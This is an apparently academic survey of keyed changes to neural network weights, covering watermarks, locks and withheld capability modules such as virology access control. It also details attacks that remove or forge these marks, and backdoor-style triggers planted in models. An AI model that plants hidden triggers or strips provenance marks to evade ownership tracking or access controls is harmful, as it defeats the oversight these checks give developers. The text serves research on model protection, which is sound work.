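# Key-Dependent and Switchable Changes to Neural Network Weights: Watermarks, Locks and Access Control

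## What it means for a model's weights to depend on a key

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training. A finished model is in practice a file of weights plus some code for combining them. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, edit it or train it further. A key-dependent change alters the weights in a way that is determined by a piece of secret information, the key, or that works only together with it. Developers use such changes to recognise their own models or the text and images those models produce, to make a copied model useless to anyone without the key, and to turn a single capability on or off. The value of such a change depends on what someone who has the weights but not the key can still do, and on how much data, computation and loss of quality that involves.

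### Weights, offsets and keys

Most of a network's weights are entries in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx, usually after another simple operation. A large language model stacks dozens of such layers.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more on new data, which changes its weights. If θ is the list of original weights, the fine-tuned weights are θ + Δ, where the offset Δ is the list of differences. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write ordinary fine-tuning this way in *LoRA* and point out that Δ then contains as many numbers as θ.

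A keyed change makes the offset depend on a secret k, so the weights become θ + Δ(k). *MOLM* (Fares, Tastan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for an image generator. The original weights stay fixed, and each binary key selects a different offset. In other schemes, the key can be a vector, a matrix, a password or a set of weight values.

A key can also shuffle or multiply weights instead of adding an offset to them. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several defences that do this. Suppose a block computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. If the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ are shuffled in the same order, the block gives the same answers, although most of its weights have moved. The difference between the new and old weights could still be called an offset, but it would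 depend on the original weights θ as well as on the key k. The notation A(θ, k), meaning an altered model computed from θ and k, covers both these changes and simple addition.

In the additive form, anyone who has both the altered weights and the original θ can subtract to find Δ(k). Shuffling or multiplying the weights only adds a step for the attacker, since Guo and colleagues found that an attacker with the public original can estimate the secret matrix and reverse its effect.

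### Low-rank offsets

An offset for a large matrix need not have as many free numbers as the matrix. A low-rank offset is the product of two thin matrices, and in the smallest case these are one column and one row. Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, and add to its matrix W the product of the column b = (1, 0, 2, 0) and the row a = (0, 1, 0, −1):

```
| 1 |                      | 0   1   0  -1 |
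| 0 |  x  [ 0  1  0 -1 ] = | 0   0   0   0 |
| 2 |                      | 0   2   0  -2 |
| 0 |                      | 0   0   0   0 |
```

The new layer computes Wx + b(a·x), where a·x is the second entry of the input minus the fourth. When those entries are equal, as in x = (3, 5, 1, 5), the output is the same as before. For x = (3, 5, 1, 2) the difference is 3, and the output shifts by (3, 0, 6, 0). The shift is always a multiple of b. Describing this offset to W takes eight numbers, four each for a and b, whereas an arbitrary offset takes sixteen.

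Adding r such products gives an offset BA of rank at most r, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The offset depends on at most r directions in the input and changes the output along at most r directions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters in B and A together as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical width in a language model, an offset of rank 16 has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters. The full matrix has about 16.8 million, 128 times as many.

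Hu and colleagues used this saving in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a standard way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only the thin matrices B and A, and the trained pair is called a LoRA adapter. B starts at zero, so the model begins training identical to the original. When they applied rank-4 offsets to two kinds of matrix in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

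### Attached and merged adapters

If an adapter stays separate from the base weights while the model runs, the layer computes W₀x and BAx separately and adds the results. Leaving out BAx switches the adapter off exactly, because W₀ is unchanged. The owner can therefore turn an ability on and off, but so can anyone who receives the file. If a developer published the base weights with a watermark in a separate adapter, any user could avoid the watermark by not loading the adapter.

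The alternative is to merge the update into the weights by computing W = W₀ + BA once and storing only the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original. An owner who still has B and A can undo the merge by subtracting BA, as Hu and colleagues note, apart from rounding error. Someone who has only W cannot, because W − B′A′ could be the original matrix for any thin matrices B′ and A′, and W alone is not enough to determine which candidate is right.

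This protection weakens if the stranger can get the original weights, which may be on a public website. If they are not, the stranger may be able to reconstruct them. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a base model's weights almost perfectly from 5 to 12 merged models that shared it. The stranger may not need the exact original if some further training weakens the offset's effect enough.

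### What the key is for, and where it lives

Keyed changes serve three purposes. A watermark lets the owner recognise a model or its outputs but does not restrict their use. A lock makes the model, or one of its abilities, useless without the key. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) calls watermarks passive and locks active, because a watermark can help to prove ownership after a theft but does not stop the thief from running the model. The third purpose is to switch one capability on or off without affecting the rest of the model, so that, for instance, a vetted laboratory has access to virology knowledge that the general public does not. The purposes can overlap. *CHIP* (2025) replaces some layers of an image classifier with "passport" layers, which carry the owner's signature and also restrict normal use to a registered user with the right passport.

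Schemes also differ in where they put the key, and this largely decides what an attacker has to work with.

The key can be contained in the offset added to the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The user runs the model normally, without a key, and the text comes out marked. The attacker has the offset, but only merged into the weights, and the owner keeps the unmarked weights private.

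The key can instead be part of the input. Pei and colleagues built a lock in which noise inside an image classifier spoils its answers by default. An authorised user alters the image very slightly so that 32 chosen bits of the first layer's output match the secret key, and the model then cancels the noise. A random image has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing this check, so guessing is impractical. However, the design assumes that an attacker can only send queries, and someone with the model file could look for the noise and delete it. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) ties the required input pattern to a particular hardware device, so that a stolen model performs well only on the authorised machine.

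Other schemes inject the key as a signal partway through the computation. *SpanKey* (2026) replaces a layer's output h with h + γk, where k is the key and γ sets the signal's strength. Any vector in a secret low-dimensional space is a legitimate key, so the owner can keep the space as the long-term secret and draw any number of keys from it.

Finally, the key can be a set of weights that the developer holds back. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds small modules to each layer of a language model and trains each module on one sensitive field, such as virology. The layer's output is the sum of a core part and the modules, each multiplied by 1 (on) or 0 (off). A recipient whose copy lacks the virology module has to train the ability back in, because there is no password to guess or noise to delete. If the module is in the file but switched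 off, the recipient can turn it on by changing the 0 to 1.

These ideas developed over about a decade. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a network. They trained its weights so that an owner could extract a string of bits from them with a secret matrix. This requires access to the suspect's weights, which a thief will not hand over willingly, so in 2018 several groups turned to backdoors, meaning unusual responses to secret inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to give agreed wrong labels to a secret set of images, which an owner can check by sending queries. Next came locks, which either encrypt the weights or rely on training the network to fail without authorisation. After 2021, researchers used LoRA to make keyed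 changes with little compute, first in image generators. The low-rank offsets for marking text and the withheld modules described above date from 2026.

### What the attacker holds

An attacker with weight access has the model file and can read, edit and retrain it. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and see outputs. These are called white-box and black-box access, and the survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, adds a grey-box level, at which some internal information leaks. The same terms also describe the access of whoever checks for a watermark. Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, sort watermarks by whether the owner needs the suspect model's weights or only its outputs to verify them. A "black-box watermark" in this sense is one the owner can verify through queries, even though the thief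 may well have the whole file.

Showing that a scheme withstands attackers who can only query the model does not show that it withstands attackers who have the weights. Fares and colleagues tested their image watermark against people who never see the generator's weights, whereas Bakshi and colleagues designed theirs for weights that anyone can download. The attacker's other resources also matter, especially the original weights, training data and computing power. No watermark can stop an attacker with unlimited data and computing power from training an unwatermarked model from scratch.

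Adi and colleagues exclude this case by calling a backdoor persistent only if any procedure that removes it and keeps the model accurate would, in the same time, produce an equally accurate model from any other starting point. Stealing the weights would then save the thief no work. Few practical schemes are likely to meet this strict standard, but the effort of an attack should still be compared with the effort of training a model, since the attacker can always do that instead.

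### Removal, forgery and the measures of success

Removal means disabling a watermark or lock while the model, or the marked output, stays useful. It lets a thief deny that a model is stolen. Forgery means making an unmarked model or output pass as marked, or producing a false key that passes verification, which lets someone claim a model they never made. Adi and colleagues therefore require that nobody can make a key that fits models they have never seen, and that knowing the public part of a key does not help anyone fake the secret part.

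A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. Most detectors compare a score with a threshold, so both rates are needed to judge them, because a detector that flags everything catches every marked item. Suppose 10,000 of a million texts carry a watermark. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9,000 of them correctly and 9,900 other texts wrongly. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags 99. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed ceiling on false positives.

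*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tests how well OpenStamp's detector works after a released model is modified, using 64-token passages from two language models with about seven billion weights each. Storing the weights at lower precision, or setting 30% of them to zero, left true positive rates between 85.6% and 94.8%. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary web text, the rate was 28.8% for Llama-2-7B and 11.6% for Mistral-7B. None of the 500 unmarked passages per model triggered a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Those passages came from unmarked versions of the same models, so the test does not show how often the detector would flag human-written text.

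Utility cost is what legitimate users lose because of the keyed change. The usual measure is the drop in a quality score between the original and the altered model, but speed, memory and training compute also count, and schemes differ in which of these they affect. A merged offset adds no delay, while Pei and colleagues reject locks that decrypt the weights for every query as too slow for small devices. Roland and colleagues' method requires extra training compute, but less than filtering the data separately for each set of capabilities. It produces one model with five such sets in a single run, while filtering would take five runs.

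## Signatures read directly from the weights

Uchida and colleagues introduced a watermark that an owner reads from a suspect model's weights using a secret matrix, without running the model. Many later schemes follow the same pattern.

### Reading and writing the bits

Uchida and colleagues marked convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image classifiers. Each layer is a set of small filters whose order is arbitrary, so the owner averages the weights over all the filters to get a single list w of M numbers. The key is a matrix X with M columns and one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each entry in its row by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

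Take w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3) and a key with three rows:

```
row of X             total                       bit
( 1   0  -1   2)     0.2 - 0.4 + 0.6  =  0.4      1
(-1   1   0  -1)    -0.2 - 0.1 - 0.3  = -0.6      0
( 0   2   1  -1)    -0.2 + 0.4 - 0.3  = -0.1      0
```

If the owner's message is 101, the third bit is wrong. Adding 0.05 times the third row to w gives (0.2, 0, 0.45, 0.25). The totals become 0.25, −0.45 and 0.20, which decode to 101.

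Training makes corrections of this kind a little at a time. It minimises E₀ + λE_R, where E₀ is the model's ordinary error on its task, E_R is a penalty for wrong bits, and λ sets how much the penalty counts (0.01 in the experiments). The penalty is

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

where bⱼ is the wanted bit and yⱼ is the total for row j, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing this penalty moves w in proportion to Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ)Xⱼ. Each row of the key pushes the weights in its own direction, and the rows whose bits are furthest from the message push hardest.

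Uchida and colleagues also wrote the mark into a finished classifier without retraining it on its task. A weak edit left 32% of the bits wrong, and an edit strong enough to fix every bit raised the error rate on test images from 8.04% to 10.57%. When the network learned the task and a 256-bit message together, with the message in a layer with M = 576, the error rate was 7.97%, no worse than without a mark. Longer messages need larger layers. Writing 2,048 bits into 1,152 numbers imposes conflicting constraints, and the error rate rose to 8.93%. All 256 bits survived further training on the same images. They also survived pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, of up to 65% of the layer. At 80%, two bits were wrong.

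A match is only evidence if an unmarked model would rarely produce it. When the entries of X come from a normal distribution, and the model had nothing to do with X, each total is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The chance of matching at least 60 bits out of 64 is then the chance of at most four wrong coin tosses:

(1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴

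This is about 1 in 27 trillion. The calculation assumes that the owner fixed both the key and the message before seeing the suspect's weights.

### Hiding the mark

With random keys, Uchida and colleagues saw little difference between the weights of marked and unmarked models. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the penalty does change the statistical distribution of the weights. The change revealed the presence of a mark and its length in bits, and they used the length to overwrite the mark. This may be because the penalty, E_R, keeps shrinking as the totals move further from zero, so training keeps pushing the weights outward along the rows of X even after every bit is correct.

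Wang and Kerschbaum's later scheme, *RIGA* (2021), hides the mark by adversarial training. A second network, the detector, learns to tell the marked layer's weights from those of ordinary models. The marked model gets a third penalty, which grows when the detector succeeds. The two networks train in alternation until the marked weights look ordinary.

To test this, Wang and Kerschbaum trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked digit classifiers for each scheme they compared, then trained a new detector to separate them. The detector was right more than 95% of the time on Uchida's marks and on RIGA's marks without the hiding step. With that step, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. To use this attack, a thief would need to train a similar collection of models, which takes far more work than training one model honestly. Hiding the mark also takes the owner a lot of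 work, because RIGA needs examples of ordinary weights. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked models for each of their three tasks, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but not for a large language model.

Accuracy hardly changed. With a 256-bit mark, it went from 97.92% to 97.8% on digits, from 95.05% to 96.15% on a face dataset, and from 83.89% to 83.33% on product reviews.

### Overwriting and false keys

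A thief who knows the method can train a new message into the same layer with a new key, which may spoil the owner's bits. Uchida and colleagues tried this with a second 256-bit mark. It flipped 30.9% of the original bits in the layer with M = 576, 8.6% with M = 1,152 and 0.4% with M = 2,304. This trend is expected because 256 rows can push along 44% of the available dimensions in the smallest layer but only 11% in the largest. Even with 30.9% of its bits flipped, the original mark is still detectable, since about 177 of the 256 bits match, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion.

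RIGA makes overwriting harder by replacing the matrix X with a small neural network that reads the message. This reader trains alongside the model and also learns to return random messages for unmarked weights, since otherwise it could return the owner's message for any input. Wang and Kerschbaum tested an attacker who knew everything, including the training data and the location of the mark, except the reader's parameters. Overwriting with messages of 256 or 512 bits caused no bit errors in the owner's message.

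An attacker can make a false key without changing the weights. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) froze a classifier that carried one of Uchida's watermarks and chose a different 256-bit message. They then adjusted a new key matrix until it extracted that message from the weights. This took about 50 seconds, 2.5% of the training time, and needed no training data. The false key extracted all 256 bits correctly, even after the classifier had been fine-tuned for another task, and its entries had almost the same distribution as the real key's.

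A thief can forge a key with even less computation by drawing a random row for each bit and reversing the row's signs if it gives the wrong bit. In the toy example, the row (1, 0, −1, 2) gives 1 and the row (−1, 0, 1, −2) gives 0. This method produces a perfect match to any message without optimisation, and the reversed rows are as plausible as the originals. The 1-in-27-trillion calculation does not apply here because the thief chose the key after seeing the weights.

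Fan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for any scheme in which the model's accuracy does not depend on the key. RIGA has the same problem, since a thief can train their own reader. Wang and Kerschbaum rely on timestamps to resolve it. Before releasing the model, the owner records a hash of the key in a dated register. A hash function turns any data into a short string that changes unpredictably when the data change, so the entry commits the owner to the key without disclosing it. A thief who fits a key after the release can only register it with a later date.

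### A key that selects its own weights

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025; also AAAI 2026) addresses both attacks with a scheme called NeuralMark. The owner draws a random key matrix K and uses its hash as the message, b = H(K). The owner also uses b to choose which weights will carry the mark, laying copies of it end to end along the layer's weights and keeping only those that line up with a 1. After several rounds of this, the owner averages the remaining weights in groups and reads the averages with K, much as in Uchida's method.

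Suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's bits are 1010 and a thief's are 0110. After one round, the owner keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the thief keeps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so they share four. After a second round, the owner keeps 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the thief keeps 3, 6, 11 and 14, so they share none. The image experiments used four rounds, which leave about one weight in sixteen. If the two selections behave like independent random ones, the thief keeps about a sixteenth of the weights the owner keeps.

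Reversing the signs of a row no longer works, because any change to K produces a new message and a new selection of weights. Yao and colleagues show that the hash alone would not be enough if claimants could choose the weights freely. A forger could set K to the identity matrix, so that each bit is the sign of one weight, compute the hash and then pick 256 weights with the right signs. Using the hash to select the weights prevents this, so the forger can only guess. Verification requires a match above 88.29%, or at least 227 of 256 bits, which a guess achieves with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸.

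In the experiments, false keys matched 100% of the bits under Uchida's method and about 49% under NeuralMark. The NeuralMark result agrees with the calculation, but it comes from ten random forgeries, so the experiments did not test a cleverer attack on it.

To test overwriting, Yao and colleagues trained a watermarked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The attacker then retrained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 while embedding their own watermark.

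| Attacker's learning rate | Uchida's mark: bits matching | Accuracy | NeuralMark: bits matching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 93.30% | 100% | 93.65% |
| 0.005 | 73.04% | 92.17% | 99.60% | 91.76% |
| 0.01 | 62.10% | 91.79% | 92.18% | 91.58% |
| 0.1 | 47.26% | 79.68% | 50.78% | 75.2% |

NeuralMark is clearly more robust, although the strict threshold makes the gap look larger than it is. A 73.04% match is 187 bits, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion trials, so an owner who had registered the key in advance would still have strong evidence. A different attack setting does remove Uchida's mark. When the attacker kept the lowest learning rate but gave the new mark's penalty 1,000 times its usual weight, only 53.90% of the old bits matched, and accuracy was still 92.89%. NeuralMark kept every bit under the same attack. Removal took 100 passes through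 the training data, half as many as the original training.

Yao and colleagues count the highest learning rate as a failed attack because it ruins the model. But an attacker could then recover accuracy with gentler training, so the 75.2% figure may overstate the final loss. The attacker's own mark could also be read without error in every overwriting test, which leaves two valid marks in one model. Yao and colleagues reply that the owner can show a trusted verifier a copy with only the original mark, while the attacker cannot produce a copy with only the new one.

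Embedding a NeuralMark signature adds little training time and had little effect on accuracy in a test on ResNet-18. One pass through the data took 25.19 seconds instead of 23.60, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.34% with the mark and 76.23% without. Yao and colleagues also marked two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, while training them with rank-4 LoRA. They could read every bit of the signatures, and a standard text-quality score moved from 69.36 to 69.59 for the smaller model and from 68.7 to 67.73 for the larger. A separate threat is reordering or rescaling neurons, which can make a signature unreadable without changing what the model does. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, however, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) restored the signatures they tested.

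### A mark that stays dormant

*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) keeps the key out of the released weights. The key is a secret offset δ for one layer. The released model, with weights θ, treats every image normally. When the owner adds δ, the model with weights θ + δ gives an agreed wrong label to any image that carries a small trigger pattern. Training therefore has to produce correct labels for clean images with and without δ, correct labels for trigger images without δ, and the agreed label for trigger images with δ.

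The released models were about as accurate as unmarked ones on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and the unlocked models responded to the trigger as intended at least 99.9% of the time. Unlocking could reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80.85% to 67.63% with δ in the first layer, but only from 81.63% to 80.51% with δ in the fourth. Users never run the unlocked model, so this loss affects only the check.

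A claimant has to show that the unlocked model classifies both clean and trigger images correctly. A random offset δ usually ruins the model's accuracy, and none of the 100 that Fu and Li tried passed. A forger who has the weights would fit an offset instead of guessing one. To prevent this, a trusted authority issues each δ by applying a one-way function to a string from the user. Fu and Li allow up to 5% errors on each kind of image. Taken literally, that limit would reject their own CIFAR-10 models, which misclassify at least 19% of clean images when unlocked, so they must have used a looser criterion for the passes they report.

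Fu and Li also argue that a thief would need a lot of training to add a dormant mark to a stolen model. The thief gets an offset δ′ from the authority and must fine-tune θ until the model works both with and without the offset. Fu and Li treat θ as a random draw from the many solutions that training could have reached. If δ′ is large and has few zeros, they reason, θ + δ′ is close to a normally distributed point in the whole space of possible weights, and training from there is as hard as training from scratch. This argument is about forgery and does not cover removal of the owner's mark.

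This does not follow. If a trained weight is 0.8 and the offset is 50, a stranger can learn very little from the sum of 50.8, but the thief knows both the sum and the offset and can subtract. The thief also starts with a model that already works without δ′, and the offset changes only one layer, so the other layers keep their trained weights. The theorem's conditions also allow a rank-one offset (a column b times a row a) with large entries everywhere. Such an offset has no effect on any input x with a·x = 0, so adding it is very different from starting from random weights.

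The statistical step is weak as well. Adding one random offset to one set of weights does not produce a normal distribution, and the offsets in the experiments had entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning might still be slow, because a large δ′ can overwhelm a layer's normal signal. Comparing the training time from θ with the time from random weights would show whether it is, but Fu and Li report no such experiment.

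In separate tests of removal, they fine-tuned nine marked models for 100 passes over a fifth of the training data, and only one failed verification, at a single checkpoint. Marked CIFAR-10 models still passed after losing 97% of the neurons in their last convolutional layer. The fine-tuning was mild, at a fifth of the original learning rate, so it doesn't show what a stronger attack would do.

A thief can also avoid using the stolen weights by training a new network to imitate the stolen one's answers. Fu and Li call OVLA immune to this because the answers do not reveal the trigger. But their proof shows that another network can give nearly the same answers on clean images and ignore the trigger when δ is added, so the thief's copy can be free of the mark. Wang and Kerschbaum accept the same limit for RIGA, since a signature that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged cannot pass to a copy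 trained on that behaviour.

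## Keyed changes that leave the model's function intact

Some changes to a network's weights, even large ones, do not affect its behaviour. An owner can use them to mark a model, an attacker to scramble someone else's mark, and a developer to make a published model harder to edit. Anyone can still run the altered model without a key. A later section covers models that need a key signal while they run.

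### Different weights, same output

A parameter symmetry is a change g to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input x and every setting θ of the weights, so that f(x; gθ) = f(x; θ). *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls such a symmetry universal, as opposed to an accidental one that holds only for particular weights.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the results. ReLU, a common simple operation, then replaces negative values with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden values times their outgoing weights. For the input (1, 1), four versions of this network compute:

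| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Hidden values before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 8 |
| Swap the units | (3, −1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 8 |
| Rescale the first unit | (2, 4) and (3, −1) | 1 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| Rotate | (3, 0.4) and (1, −2.2) | 2 and −1 | 3.4 and −1.2 | 8 without ReLU, 6.8 with it |

Swapping the units only relabels them. Rescaling a unit leaves the output unchanged because doubling its incoming weights doubles its value, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. Any positive factor α works, since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z).

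The last row mixes the two units. If A holds the incoming weights and B the outgoing ones, the change replaces A with RA and B with BRᵀ. R is the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. For any rotation, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so BRᵀRA = BA. This works only if the second layer receives the first layer's output directly. A ReLU between them would turn −1.2 into 0 and change the output to 6.8.

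The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. For a single layer of 4,096 units, n! has about 13,000 digits.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow changes of basis that leave their output unchanged. An attention head uses one matrix, W_Q, to compute "queries" and another, W_K, to compute "keys" (unrelated to secret keys), and then uses only the products of queries and keys. Replacing W_Q with W_Q·P and W_K with W_K·(Pᵀ)⁻¹ leaves those products unchanged for any invertible matrix P. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position in the text, and in those models P must consist of two-by-two blocks that rotate and rescale.

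### A different copy for each customer

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses these symmetries to trace leaks. Each customer gets a copy of the language model that has different weights but computes the same function. In the notation A(θ, k) from the first section, k is the customer's identity number, and A reorders, rescales or rotates the weights θ according to k.

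To store the number, the owner draws 256 random permutations in advance for each block of the network, and one byte of the number selects one of them. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with two blocks each, so permutations can hold 64 bytes. Rescaling holds another 64 bytes and changes to the queries and keys hold 32, for a total of 160. To read a byte from a leaked copy, the owner applies all 256 options to the original weights and picks the closest match.

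Marking requires no training. Permuting the weights took 3.5 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion, without a GPU. A full reading takes about 20 minutes, so Fernandez and colleagues also tested a quick one that compares only 100 rows of each matrix. The quick reading recovered every byte after they set half the weights to zero, and after they fine-tuned one marked model. When they stored the weights at three bits each, the quick reading recovered 72% of the permutation bytes and the full reading recovered all of them. With strong random noise, the quick reading recovered 51.4% and the full reading 99.6%. Even 51.4% is enough to identify a customer, since 8 matches in 64 bytes would occur by chance only about once in 100 million trials.

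In exact arithmetic the copies would give identical answers. With 16-bit weights, rounding changed about 0.2% of predicted tokens for each kind of symmetry alone and 1.77% for all three together.

An attacker who knows the method can remove the mark just as easily, by applying a new random permutation to each block. This takes seconds, needs no training data and causes almost no loss of quality. The new order is equally likely whichever permutation the owner used, so no reading method can recover those bytes. Using several kinds of symmetry helps only if the attacker overlooks one of them. Fernandez and colleagues accept that the owner could still recognise the model but could not tell who leaked it.

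### Scrambling someone else's signature

The same changes can scramble a signature like Uchida's, which the owner reads by multiplying a list of weights by a secret matrix. In the previous section's toy example, the marked weights (0.2, 0, 0.45, 0.25) gave the message 101. If an attacker swaps the second and fourth weights, the three totals become −0.25, 0.05 and 0.95, and the message becomes 011. In a real network, the attacker reorders the filters in the layer before the marked one, then reorders the marked layer's input weights to match. Uchida's method averages over the marked layer's filters, so their order doesn't affect the message, but the order of the layer's inputs does.

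In *And Then There Were None*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) combine three such changes. They shuffle the units in each layer, rescale randomly chosen units and flip the signs of some weights. When a normalisation layer follows, the attacker can compensate for the flipped signs by also reversing the signs of that layer's multiplier and stored average. They attacked nine published schemes, including Uchida's and RIGA, and reduced the extracted messages to nearly random bits. The attack needs no training data and no knowledge of which scheme the owner used, or whether the model is marked at all.

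A year later, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, added "dummy" units that change the size of each layer. For example, two new units with the same incoming weights cancel each other if their outgoing weights are 4 and −4. An attacker can also split a real unit. In the small network above, the unit with an outgoing weight of 2 could become two units that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights of 5 and −3.

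Most of the nine verification procedures could not run on the enlarged layers. Yan and colleagues therefore removed the units with the smallest weights until each layer had its expected size, and then tried to read the mark. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy units made verification fail. An image classifier with Uchida's mark was 91.55% accurate both before and after the attack.

They also tested a defender who knows how the attack works and merges units whose incoming weights are proportional. This removed all the dummy units, but none of the nine signatures became readable, because the attacker had also rescaled the units by unknown amounts. To recover the signatures, the defender needs the original marked model as a reference for the units' order and scale.

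### Recovering the order, or avoiding it

Uchida's signature is still present after scrambling because it lies in the values of the weights, and restoring their original order and scale makes it readable again. Scrambling does erase the customer numbers in Fernandez's scheme, because they are encoded in the order of the weights.

One early defence, *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021), uses specially generated inputs to identify each unit. Jiang and colleagues' recovery method, mentioned in the previous section, also runs test inputs through the suspect model. It treats units with proportional responses as duplicates, merges them or deletes them if they cancel out, and adjusts every later layer that uses them. It then matches the result to a clean copy of the marked model. This restored all nine signatures in four types of image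 classifier, usually in about ten seconds.

The clean copy matters more than Jiang and colleagues suggest when they call it optional. Without it for comparison, they report agreement with the signature of between 33% and 61% for eight of the nine schemes, roughly what guessing would give. Only RIGA's mark stayed readable, at about 90% or more. All their classifiers were trained on handwritten digits, and their method does not carry reorderings through attention layers, so it would need further development to work on language models.

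An owner can instead tie the mark to quantities that the symmetries do not affect. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the products of queries and keys, in which P and its inverse cancel. From these products for a few chosen tokens, the owner builds a matrix M. (The printed algorithm is unclear here, because its formula gives one number per token where the next step needs a whole row.) The owner selects 50 other tokens and edits their rows in the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The edits make each row give approximately zero when its entries are reordered by a secret permutation and the result is multiplied by M.

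To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the multiplication with the secret permutations and with many random ones. A row counts as a match if the secret permutation's result is among the 20% closest to zero, and the owner claims the model if at least 30 of the 50 rows match. For an unrelated key, each row has a 20% chance of matching, so the chance of at least 30 matches is about 7 in 10 billion. With 100,000 customers, the chance that at least one wrong customer's key passes is 0.007%.

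The edits change the model's function slightly, but Llama3-8B averaged 65.58 on ten benchmarks with a typical mark and 65.56 without. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three marked models on up to 100,000 examples. In every test, at least 32 of the 50 rows (64%) still matched, just enough for detection. Some of these figures need checking, because one set of results for Gemma-2B has 100% of the rows in the closest 1% but only 94% in the closest 10%, which is impossible within a single run. Storing the weights at four bits left detection at 100%, except in one version of Gemma-2B, where it fell to 84%. When several customers averaged their copies of Llama3-8B to blur the marks, the owner could detect up to eight of them in the best setting.

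Reordering can also affect the embedding rows, so the owner first has to realign them with the original embedding matrix by looking for the most similar entries. Guo and colleagues list permutation, rescaling and invertible matrices among the attacks the scheme resists, but they give no measurements for them. A stronger attack also seems possible, in which the attacker rotates the embeddings and adjusts the other weights to compensate. This could work because the three models normalise each list of numbers by its overall size, which a rotation does not change. After a rotation, matching entries one by one would fail, although an owner with the original embeddings could calculate the rotation and undo it.

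### Controlling who can edit a model

*Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), an MIT course report, uses symmetries to control editing. Some methods that adapt a model by training few parameters depend on the form in which the developer published it. IA3, for example, multiplies individual hidden values by trained factors, one per unit. If the developer first applies a secret rotation, everyone can still run the model, but the same edit no longer has this simple form. Someone with the key can undo the rotation, make the edit and rotate the model back.

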